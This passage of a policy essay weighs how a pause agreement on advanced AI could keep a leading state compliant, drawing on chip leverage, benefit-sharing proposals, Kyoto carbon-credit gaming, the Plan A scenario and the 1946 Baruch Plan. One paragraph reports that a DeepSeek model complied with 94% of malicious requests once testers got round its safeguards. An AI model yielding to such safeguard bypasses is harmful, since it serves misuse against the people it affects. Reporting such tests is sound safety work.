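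A cut-off would also work slowly, because the leader could break out using chips it had already installed. A shortage of photoresists or rare earths would affect only the supply of new chips. Withdrawing the engineers who service chip-making machines might work faster. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to stop servicing some of these machines in China, and the Netherlands could in principle do the same to a leader that broke out.

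Offering these materials is also risky because more chips would speed up a secret programme. A laggard that gave the leader cheaper chip inputs would be helping it prepare a breakout. Rare earths for cars or wind turbines would be a safer offer, if inspectors could tell where they went.

The leverage will probably weaken as the United States builds its own factories, but not soon. Even with TSMC's investment, the US share of leading-edge chip manufacturing is likely to reach only about 28% by 2032.

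### Security concessions

China could offer the United States restraint on the practices that American officials cite as reasons they have to stay ahead. Anthropic accuses the Chinese government of hacking companies and governments around the world, and Chinese developers of using smuggled chips. It also complains of distillation attacks, in which a developer opens thousands of fake accounts with a rival's AI model and trains its own model on the answers. China could agree to curb all three. It could also stop its developers from releasing their most dangerous models with open weights, which let anyone download a model and strip its safeguards.

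Anthropic loses business when rivals copy its models, so it is not a neutral source. But some of the evidence comes from elsewhere. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

A promise to stop hacking would cost Beijing little money, and Beijing could resume hacking the day after the United States broke the agreement. But Washington would struggle to tell whether China was keeping the promise. A Chinese commitment not to use force against Taiwan would be worth far more to the United States, which depends on TSMC, but Beijing has always refused to give one.

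### A larger share for the leader

The agreement's own terms can favour the leader. They might allow it more chips, give it more votes in a joint laboratory or put the laboratory on its territory, as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed Britain and the United States more battleship tonnage than Japan. These terms need no budget, and if they give the leader the share of control it would expect from a race, other states may not need to pay it as well. The lagging state would then have a stronger reason to cheat, however.

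Every signatory would have to agree to the shares, and they would probably differ on how to measure the lead. Washington would want to measure it in chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Beijing could reply that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. If the trend of the past ten years continued, China would have twice as many of these researchers as the United States by 2028. A government that expects to overtake its rival would be reluctant to give up its future share.

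The other members could suspend the leader's extra votes after a breach. A laboratory on the leader's soil would be harder to recover, because the leader could take it over. A site in a third country would be safer for the other members but worth less to the leader.

### Who has to be paid

Governments would sign the agreement, but companies and investors would bear most of the financial loss. Money paid to the US Treasury would not compensate Alphabet's shareholders unless Congress passed it on, and a tariff cut might mainly benefit soybean farmers. The companies would have a strong reason to lobby against the agreement. Voters who own technology shares might join them, since these shares produced much of the recent growth in American household wealth. But many Americans also want guardrails on AI companies, and communities in several states oppose new data centres. A pause might therefore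 do a president less political damage than one would expect from the companies' losses.

Other states could pay the companies directly, for instance by signing long contracts for existing AI services and cancelling them after a breach. The companies would then have revenue to lose. But a government could still break the agreement through a military laboratory while private companies kept their contracts, so it needs something to lose as well.

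The losses would also differ between companies. A developer close to automating AI research might lose most of its expected value, while a cloud provider could rent its chips to other customers. Paying each company in proportion to its computing capacity would be simple, but would give every company a reason to buy more chips before the trigger.

### Is a lead worth more than any price?

Some people would refuse all of these offers because they think no democracy should let an authoritarian government match its power in AI, whatever that government pays. Anthropic makes many of the arguments for this view. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited what they could do, and powerful AI could remove that limit. A military could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. A lead also tends to grow, because more chips allow more experiments,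 experiments produce better algorithms, and better models help build their successors. If a democracy sold such a lead and its rival drew ahead, the rival could stop paying and the democracy could do little about it.

Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped distillation attacks. The company supports talks with China on AI safety but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. It warns that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

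This is a strong argument against letting China catch up, but a mutual pause need not allow that. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 are a commanding American lead and a near tie. A verified pause that froze both countries where they stood would be a third scenario, in which the United States would start ahead. The argument is strongest against agreements that would divide control equally.

Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. If this is right, a lead has great but limited value, and a leader could accept compensation for giving up part of it. Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States leverage to win China's cooperation on AI governance and trade. But a leader with a larger lead also expects to gain more by racing, so other states would have to offer it more.

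Shared danger lowers that price, because a leader whose own AI systems cause a catastrophe doesn't get to enjoy its lead. The leader in Gan's model that would have to trade an 80% share of control for half needs a payment of 0.7 to obey, before monitoring costs, if advancing alone carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Since surviving with full control is worth 5 to it, each additional percentage point of risk lowers that payment by 0.05. At 30% the leader would need only 0.2, and at 34% it would need nothing. (These figures are a new calculation from the model's formulas. They hold the risk under cooperation at 10%.)

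Supporters of an American lead can answer that a lead is less risky when careful developers hold it. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that Chinese developers took fewer precautions against misuse, but it doesn't show that an American company could automate AI research safely. Under a working agreement, the Chinese companies would also be holding back.

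The disagreement is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is if the leader advances alone, and how bad life would be under a dominant rival. A government that thinks the risk is near zero, or that a rival's dominance would be almost as bad as extinction, will turn down any payment the others could afford.

### When factories made more waste to destroy

If states expect the leader to be paid for stopping, they have another reason to become the leader, and companies have a reason to exaggerate what stopping would cost them. The second problem is well documented in carbon markets.

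Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, a factory could earn credits by destroying the gas and sell them to polluters elsewhere. Destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits, which would be worth €234,000 at €20 a credit. A factory could earn more this way than from selling its refrigerant. The equipment to burn the gas cost around $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*).

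In 2015, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss published an analysis of four Russian plants that earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), both potent greenhouse gases. The plants produced far more waste gas once they could profit from destroying it, without a matching rise in useful output. At one plant, waste SF₆ rose from 2% of useful production to 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Schneider estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, more than half of the 54 million they generated.

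The plants destroyed the extra gas, so it did not warm the climate. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) explains that the harm came from the buyers, who used the credits to emit more. Similarly, laggards that paid the leader to cancel an AI project it had never meant to finish might relax their monitoring in return for nothing.

Weak supervision made the abuse easy. Host countries issued 97% of the credits in this part of the scheme without international oversight, and Russia had little reason to be strict because it could easily meet its emissions target anyway. One of the four plants never had safeguards against producing extra waste. The other three dropped theirs in 2011, and their waste output jumped immediately.

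### Fixing the baseline in the past

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a separate part of the Kyoto scheme, covered factories in developing countries and kept its safeguards, which limited each factory's credits based on its past behaviour. A factory could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest annual level between 2000 and 2004. It could count waste HFC-23 only at its lowest annual rate in those years or 3% of output, whichever was lower. A factory with a peak output of 10,000 tonnes and a lowest waste rate of 2.5% could claim credits for at most 250 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, however much it produced.

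The rules also excluded factories that had not operated for at least three years in that period. Otherwise, investors could have built factories just to collect credits. UNFCCC (2005), a text from the UN climate convention, classed the excluded factories as new facilities and acknowledged that paying new facilities could raise global production.

The limits changed what factories did. Twelve plants stopped production when they reached their cap, according to the *Note on AM0001* by the CDM Meth Panel, the scheme's own technical advisers. But the limits left some bad incentives in place. A factory might still produce up to its cap just for the credits, or keep old equipment running because a cleaner replacement would earn less. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could claim no credits.

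Officials also erred by announcing the HFC-23 programme in 2003 but basing its limits on data through 2004, so a factory could raise its waste in the meantime and earn more for years afterward. Munnings and colleagues recommend not announcing such a scheme while participants can still change the behaviour that will set their baseline.

Even so, the same economists think the CDM projects probably had almost no net effect on emissions. Without the scheme, the factories' waste would have grown with demand for refrigerant. Their baselines stayed fixed, however, so they destroyed much gas without earning credits for it. In the central estimate, this uncredited destruction roughly offset the undeserved credits. The result depends heavily on how fast waste would have grown without the scheme. Their estimates for the scheme as it probably worked range from an increase of about 118 million tonnes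 of carbon dioxide equivalent to a decrease of 503 million tonnes.

For AI, governments could set a baseline date earlier than the announcement of the payments. They would record each developer's chips and research spending on that date and ignore later additions. A company with 100,000 chips on the baseline date and 300,000 when the agreement was triggered would receive compensation for 100,000. A state that started an AI programme after the baseline date, hoping to be paid to close it, would receive nothing. Officials would still need reliable records of who owned which chips on that date.

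The amount paid for each chip matters too. The refrigerant factories made extra waste because the credits were worth far more than the waste cost to produce and destroy. If compensation covered only a small part of a chip's price, few companies would buy chips just to collect it.

A fixed baseline can't by itself stop states from racing to be first. If the payment goes to whichever state is leading when the agreement is triggered, it adds to the reward for leading. A payment of $28 billion a year would probably make little difference to companies that already plan to spend $725 billion in one year, but a much larger one might. The signatories could instead name the recipients and amounts in advance, but they would risk paying the wrong state if another one took the lead.

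An early baseline also covers less of the leader's real loss. A payment based on spending in 2025 would reflect little more than half of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. The refrigerant factories accepted conservative baselines because destroying the gas was so cheap. Every eligible factory joined, even though the Chinese government taxed the credit revenue at 65%. Munnings and colleagues caution that their results may not apply where restraint costs more, as it would for a leading AI state. The baseline would have to be early enough to prevent inflated claims but recent enough for the leader to accept the payment.

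## What could the leader offer the others, and would that keep the leader in?

The leader could also make side payments to the states behind it. It controls things they cannot buy elsewhere, above all its most capable AI models, and it could promise them a share of the models' earnings. Because these benefits would go to the other states, the offer could help keep the leader in the agreement only indirectly, by making a pause less dangerous for it.

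### How a payment to the laggard could hold the leader

Once the agreement is triggered, a leader that complies pauses its AI development. If a laggard secretly continues, it may pass the leader before anyone notices. A leader that expects this has a reason to abandon the pause first, even if it would rather have stayed in. Benefit-sharing gives the laggard less reason to race, provided it can count on a share of AI's gains and would forfeit that share by cheating. The leader can then expect the laggard to stay paused and no longer needs to race just to protect itself.

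The leader's own gain from breakout remains. It may even grow, because a laggard that keeps its promise is easier to leave behind.

Gan's payoffs for a leader with 60% of the control allow a rough comparison of complying and leaving. The calculation is new, and its probabilities are only illustrative. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 30% chance that the laggard will break out unnoticed during the pause. The leader gets 2.86 if the laggard complies and 0.6 if it doesn't, so complying is worth 2.18 on average. Suppose also that inspectors have a 20% chance of catching the leader's own breakout in time. Leaving is then worth 2.34 on average, which is more than complying, so the leader leaves.

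If the leader offers benefits that reduce its payoff by 0.2 while both states comply, and the chance of a breakout by the laggard falls to 10%, complying becomes worth 2.45 to the leader, so it gains by sharing. But leaving becomes worth 2.65, because the leader is now more likely to be racing alone. To make the leader stay, inspectors would need about a 31% chance of catching it, the same as without the benefits. If the benefits had not reduced the leader's payoff, about 21% would have been enough. The best benefits are therefore ones that a laggard values highly and the leader loses little by providing.

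The mechanism also depends on the leader fearing its rivals. Trump says the United States is a year or more ahead, and a government that believes this needs less reassurance about China.

### What the proposals offer and what they ask for

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes four kinds of benefit the United States could offer. Financial benefits include aid, new electricity grids and a percentage of the profits of an index of AI companies. Frontier AI benefits give other states supervised use of advanced American models. "Seats at the table" range from letting other states add tests that American models must pass, to giving them a say in whether to build or release those models. National security benefits include defences against bioweapons and cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, a promise of nuclear protection.

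What the leader offers, and what it asks for in return, would depend on the recipient. Allies might get monitored access to unreleased models in return for stopping the spread of weaponised AI at home. Taiwan and other states in the chip supply chain might get protection and money in return for reliable supplies and stricter export controls against rivals. Rivals might get narrow defensive systems if they halted their riskiest AI development and stopped trying to steal American models.

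In that last bargain, the rival stops and the United States keeps its lead, which it could use to slow down and work on safety. Under a triggered agreement, the leader would have to stop as well. The laggard might then accept a smaller payment, since it would also benefit from the leader's restraint, but the leader would give up more.

Justen cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent. After the Second World War, the United States sent money and modern technology to Western Europe and gained stronger allies and new markets. The precedent fits AI deals with allies better than a deal with China, because the United States wanted Western Europe to grow stronger, whereas a leader that has just paused its AI programme has reason to fear a stronger rival.

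Other proposals use chips as the reward. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, as Justen describes it, proposes a coalition, probably led by the United States, that would regulate AI at home, prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading and share benefits to compensate members for the burden of regulation. Haydn Belfield has proposed a treaty that would let states import advanced chips only if they had certified rules for frontier AI. Such offers could attract countries that import all their chips, but they would do much less to keep the United States in the agreement, because its companies design most of the chips the others want.

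*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identifies three motives for sharing: helping poorer countries grow, letting them shape their own technology, and advancing the leading states' foreign policy. The third includes using benefits to hold an agreement together, for instance by giving access only to states that follow safety rules. A leading state could share the inputs to AI development, such as chips and data, access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn.

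They also warn that sharing may be redundant, because the market already provides much of what a government might offer. People in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A promise of access therefore has value only if it covers something the market would not supply, such as a model too dangerous for general sale or a guaranteed price during a shortage.

Most of the states that would benefit are not competing to build frontier AI. Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main frontier AI states in January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. Sharing a health-care model with Kenya may do a great deal of good, but it doesn't reduce the American government's fear of a secret programme in China.

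Smaller states can still weaken a pause by staying outside it. A member could secretly move its research to one of them, or its AI scientists could emigrate there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty meant to prevent this. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while keeping today's safe AI applications available.

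MIRI's proposed agreement would let members use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially useful work. Poorer members would get technical help, and richer ones would pay most of the early cost of monitoring. States that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips, and members would ban imports of AI services from those states.

In this design, the United States and China mostly provide the rewards. The MIRI researchers concede that the United States would lose its technological lead, and offer it little in return except a lower risk of extinction. The treaty would rely mainly on threats to keep the leader in. A state that withdrew would have 12 months to help disable its own chip clusters, and if it then raced for superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions, attack its computers or seize its hardware. Until then the clusters would stay under each member's domestic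 control, so the leader would keep the means to break out of the treaty.

### Five things a leader could give

The table compares the main benefits for a laggard close behind the leader, such as China. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Benefit | Value to the laggard | Cost to the leader | Risk of spreading dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Moderate, since a rich rival mainly wants technology | Moderate, and higher if the payment grows with AI profits | Low, unless the recipient spends it on chips |
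| Monitored model access | Low for old models, high for the leader's best one | Low | Low to moderate, because users can copy a model's answers |
| Compute | High | High if the leader hands over chips, lower if it rents out supervised time | High for chips, moderate for supervised time |
| Model weights | Very high | Very high | Very high, because the recipient can remove safeguards |
| Decision rights | Low for advice, high for a veto | Low for advice, high for a veto | Low, unless members also see technical details |

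If AI makes economies grow quickly, it matters a great deal whether the leader pays a fixed sum or a fixed share of AI profits. If those profits doubled every year, a 5% share would be worth 32 times as much after five years, while a fixed sum would stay the same. A laggard would therefore prefer the share. But payments that large could fund new weapons, and Justen notes that very lucrative payments begin to look like power-sharing if the leader cannot take them back.

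Monitored access requires the least sacrifice from the leader, because the leader runs the model on its own servers, filters its answers, limits how fast it runs and can cut off a user at any time. Justen suggests offering models one to three generations behind the best. That could suit a country with no advanced models of its own, but it would offer China little. China's best models trail American ones by several months or more, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, so an older American model might be no better than what Chinese companies already have.

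Access to the leader's best model would be worth far more, especially during a pause, when nobody could legally build a better one. But if the trigger is the automation of AI research, its best model may be the one that can automate it. The leader would have to supply a version that could help design drugs but not train its successor, and testers would have to confirm that users could not get around the restriction.

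The laggard has the clearest need for compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Brookings reports that a shortage of computing power holds back Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups. The United States already uses compute to win partners, and announced major AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, says the United States should promote American computing abroad while keeping China from getting strategically useful amounts.

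Chips given to a laggard could also speed up a secret programme, as they do in Gan's model. The leader could reduce this danger by renting out time on supervised machines that run existing models but cannot train new ones. Justen also suggests chips built to block training runs above a set size, though developers have yet to perfect the hardware controls these would need.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A state with a copy can run the model without permission and alter it. Because the leader cannot take the copy back, weights are valuable to a laggard that distrusts the leader's promises. Sharing them also gives thieves a second place to steal them from. Critics raised a similar concern about civilian nuclear assistance, which may have helped some recipients towards a bomb.

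Decision rights give a laggard a say in what the leader does next without transferring any technology. The leader can ignore advice, but a veto over training or deployment is a real concession. Justen classes such a veto as power-sharing, along with model weights and offensive military technology.

### Why a share of the gains may not satisfy China

Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade China to halt its most advanced AI work. Chinese leaders could worry that the United States would break its promise once it controlled a powerful new technology, and that China would have gained little by stopping. If relations were bad enough, they might attack American data centres to prevent that. Justen therefore wants negotiators to keep power-sharing as an option.

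Power-sharing can also reduce what the leader would gain by breaking out of the agreement, which money cannot do. If the leader broke out, a laggard with its own copy of the leader's best model could restart from nearly the same point, so the leader's head start would be smaller. The more technology the leader has shared, the more its breakout would resemble an ordinary race, which is worth much less to it in Gan's model. Power-sharing can therefore partly substitute for inspections.

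Getting the leader to agree is difficult because a leader that expects to dominate a race may want compensation for sharing power equally. It also has to trust the laggard not to take the technology and break out first. The leader therefore has most reason to refuse the concessions that would do most to remove its temptation to leave the agreement.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for sharing on this scale is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* describes what would happen if governments followed the plan. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which delays it until 2040. The group estimates that it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group recommends the plan but doesn't claim that governments are likely to adopt it.

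In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments start with the hardware. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could audit. The planners expect to find about 98.5% of existing chips. They estimate that a state using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

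Both countries then follow a common ceiling on AI capabilities, which they raise together. Companies still train and sell models, and people everywhere can use them. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers use AI systems at that level to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, before anyone builds something more capable.

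Plan A would also make all AI research public to let outsiders see what each company is doing, so that governments can enforce the limits. Its planners expect dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier, and they make little effort to stop algorithms from spreading. Instead, they would steer companies towards gains from bigger training runs, which inspectors can detect more easily than new algorithms.

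China's position would improve the most, from losing the race to an enforced tie. Its companies would get research that American laboratories now keep secret, along with time to use it. American companies would lose many of their trade secrets, and Washington would lose the lead it now cites as a reason not to slow down. In return, the United States would get a lower risk of catastrophe and a view inside Chinese data centres.

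Under the plan, other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture" but says it isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI on its own. That claim is hard to reconcile with the position of the Netherlands or Taiwan, because the plan relies on their companies to control the supply of chips.

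In the scenario, output roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. An annual payment to each American citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. These figures come from the planners' own economic model and would require growth far above past rates.

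Fast growth could upset the balance even if both countries had the same AI. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that both countries could monitor.

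Under Plan A, a threat would help keep the leader in. Each country could destroy the other's data centres if it saw a dangerous breach, but it would lose its own, an arrangement the planners call mutually assured compute destruction. Plan A would also take effect about a year before superintelligence was expected, so the United States would give up its lead before that lead reached its full size. Under a triggered agreement, the United States would face the same choice later, when it had more to lose.

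### Would Washington and Beijing accept the same terms?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan assumes away the hardest part of the negotiation. Inspections to verify compliance can't make a state want the deal. China would like the access to algorithms, the time for its companies to catch up and the place near the frontier, but those are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the agreement instead kept a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

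Public statements support the American half of this. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that Washington could neither trust China nor verify what it did, and warned against handing it "the whole ball game", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Better inspections might address the concern about verification, but they would not address the objection to helping China catch up, which Plan A does deliberately.

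Friedman also questions whether China would want the deal. The Communist Party treats technological self-reliance as necessary for its own security, and it might prefer weaker AI under its control to better AI that foreign auditors could inspect. An American president also cannot deliver the American side of the deal alone, because private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

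China may not think it is losing, either. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and says China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. A confident government might not accept intrusive inspections to protect itself from a defeat it doesn't expect.

The same essay finds that the plan doesn't define decision rights. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. With no rule for settling the dispute, the president calls Xi, and they threaten each other and bargain until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. A lagging state's influence in such talks would depend on its bargaining power, and promising it a role in decisions would add little.

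Responding to the essay, a Plan A contributor argued that case-by-case bargaining with open research would still be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose something better. That is a fair defence of the plan as a whole, but it doesn't specify what a state about to give up its lead would get in return.

The best reply to Friedman is that he overstates what Washington would be giving up. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or humans to keep control of superintelligent systems built in a hurry. If that is right, the United States would be better off accepting a tie with China, because it would give up a short and dangerous lead for a better chance of surviving. The reply depends on American leaders coming to believe this. Friedman objects that the planners expect governments to change their minds once the danger becomes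 clear, when leaders could fully understand the danger and still care more about relative power.

The lead may also shrink. In the discussion of the critical essay, the Plan A contributor pointed out that a state that is falling behind usually has more reason than the leader to want a deal. If China caught up, it would need the agreement less and the United States would need it more. There might be a period when the lead was small enough for Washington to accept a near-tie but large enough for Beijing to want one. A trigger tied to automated research could easily miss that period, because automation may widen the gap just as the limits take effect.

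Astral Codex Ten offers another reply, that AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. This would help if the two governments mainly wanted their citizens to be richer. But a government that fears domination by its rival also cares about their relative strength, which doubling both economies would not change.

Friedman's argument is stronger against Plan A than against agreements in general. In Gan's model, both sides do better than they would in a race if the leader keeps 60% of the control and makes a modest payment to the laggard. Real governments may find no such terms, but the two outcomes that Friedman rules out, a Chinese catch-up and a decisive American advantage, are far apart. A pause that left the United States modestly ahead, combined with benefits that China valued, would fall between them. Neither government has said whether it would accept such a deal.

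Some American analysts would rather widen the gap before making any offer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the lead over China to gain time and leverage in negotiations. They also want governments to define in advance when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. If it reached that point, governments would give companies incentives to move resources into safety work and wider use of existing AI. This resembles a triggered agreement within one country, with the incentives going to companies. A longer lead would also give Washington more to lose by stopping, as with Anthropic's similar strategy.

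### A smaller bargain

The planners give something like Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, according to Friedman. They estimate a 48% chance that the agreement, once made, would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Friedman would begin with narrower exchanges. The United States and China could notify each other about large projects, allow limited visits to civilian data centres and test models together for specific catastrophic abilities. The United States could relax some export controls while China met stated conditions.

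The Associated Press reports that US-led restrictions bar China from the most advanced AI chips, so conditional relief would offer something Chinese companies plainly want. Washington could stop future shipments after a breach, but it would not get back the chips it had already sold. A few small exchanges before the trigger would also let each government see how the other behaves, with stakes low enough that either could absorb the loss. These exchanges would do less to restrain a leader once automated research began, because a breakout could then be worth far more than anything the leader had gained from them.

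## Why did the offer in the 1946 Baruch Plan fail?

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have taken over the dangerous parts of atomic energy, while every country could have used the rest for electricity, medicine and research. The Soviet Union, which was already trying to build a bomb, refused. The plan would have shared power as well as benefits, because the United States would eventually have handed over the technology itself.

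Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) studies the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about new technologies such as AI. It calls the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes, each of which might have been enough on its own. For side payments, the question is whether a better offer could have overcome any of these causes.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

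In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and the public administrator David Lilienthal, who served as chairman. Their plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) did not trust inspectors to enforce a simple ban on the bomb. They wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. Anyone else who ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would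 not have to prove that a government meant to build a weapon.

The consultants also planned for the authority's collapse. The authority could not defend its plants against the countries that hosted them, so the consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations. If one government seized the plants on its soil, others could seize theirs and start from a similar position. A lagging AI state would have similar protection if it held a copy of the leader's best model.

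In 1946, all the plants that could make material for bombs were in the United States. The consultants acknowledged that other nations could feel safer only as the authority built similar plants on their territory, which would take years.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the authority and the proposal to spread its plants around the world, but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining.

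Baruch also added penalties. Any country that held an illegal bomb, seized one of the authority's plants or obstructed its work would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto Security Council action, and Baruch wanted to remove that right in cases involving atomic weapons. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A long debate in the Council could have used up much of that time.

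The benefits received less attention. Countries would get research reactors, radioactive tracers and some atomic power. The authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which experts wrongly believed would be useless for bombs. Baruch offered no money and no help with postwar rebuilding.

### Who would have given up what, and when

The United States would have stopped making bombs, disposed of its existing ones and shared its know-how once controls were working and penalties were in place, but Baruch gave no date for this. Acheson's committee had already noted, in a letter accompanying the consultants' report, that the United States could keep making bombs even after the authority opened.

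The table follows the order that the consultants and Acheson's committee proposed.

| Step | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union would give up |
|---|---|---|
| UN talks | Enough theory for delegates to judge the plan | Little |
| Control of raw materials | Most of its remaining scientific secrets and control of its ore | The secrecy of its ore deposits, then control of them |
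| Control of production | Its plants and the know-how to run them | Any dangerous plants of its own |
| Control of explosives | Its bombs and the knowledge of how to build them | Any weapons research of its own |

The early American disclosures had some value. Acheson's committee estimated that the first might save a well-equipped rival up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. But the second step would have been much more dangerous for Moscow, because an authority that controlled Soviet uranium could have cut off the Soviet programme's supply before it produced a bomb, while the United States still had its bombs and plants. The consultants reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, their country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

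Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, thought the order of the plan's steps was unfair. He argued that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the United States didn't know about its scientific progress and its uranium and thorium, and that Washington wanted to learn about both before it decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call the early survey of raw materials a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn with little to lose.

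On paper, the survey treated everyone alike, since it would have covered the whole world and Baruch promised that all members would see the results. It might also have exposed a secret American effort to buy up the world's ore, which General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, said already controlled 97% of uranium output. But the Soviet Union still depended on concealing its progress, while the United States had already shown at Hiroshima what it could do.

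### Gromyko's reply and the end of the talks

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. They would pass laws to punish violations within six months, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the time. Committees under the Security Council would supervise the agreement and the exchange of scientific information, and the great powers would keep their vetoes.

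This would have left the United States without bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians don't think Moscow expected Washington to accept. It probably wanted a propaganda advantage and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

Soviet cables suggest that Moscow shifted slightly in the six months after Baruch spoke, though *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the atomic bomb, describes both sides as having kept to their positions. The historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies in November, and Stalin approved. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Holloway cautions that Stalin and Molotov may not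 have thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, so it did not advance.

Congress made the American promise of benefits harder to believe. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bomb. Congress did not relax it broadly until 1954, after President Eisenhower had proposed the Atoms for Peace programme.

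The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Groves had usually predicted that it would need twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries might catch up within four years.

### Would a larger share have made the order acceptable?

*Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Offering more cheap electricity at the end would not have resolved that objection, because the Soviet Union would have spent years without a bomb while its rival still had some, and would have received the benefits only if the United States completed the later steps.

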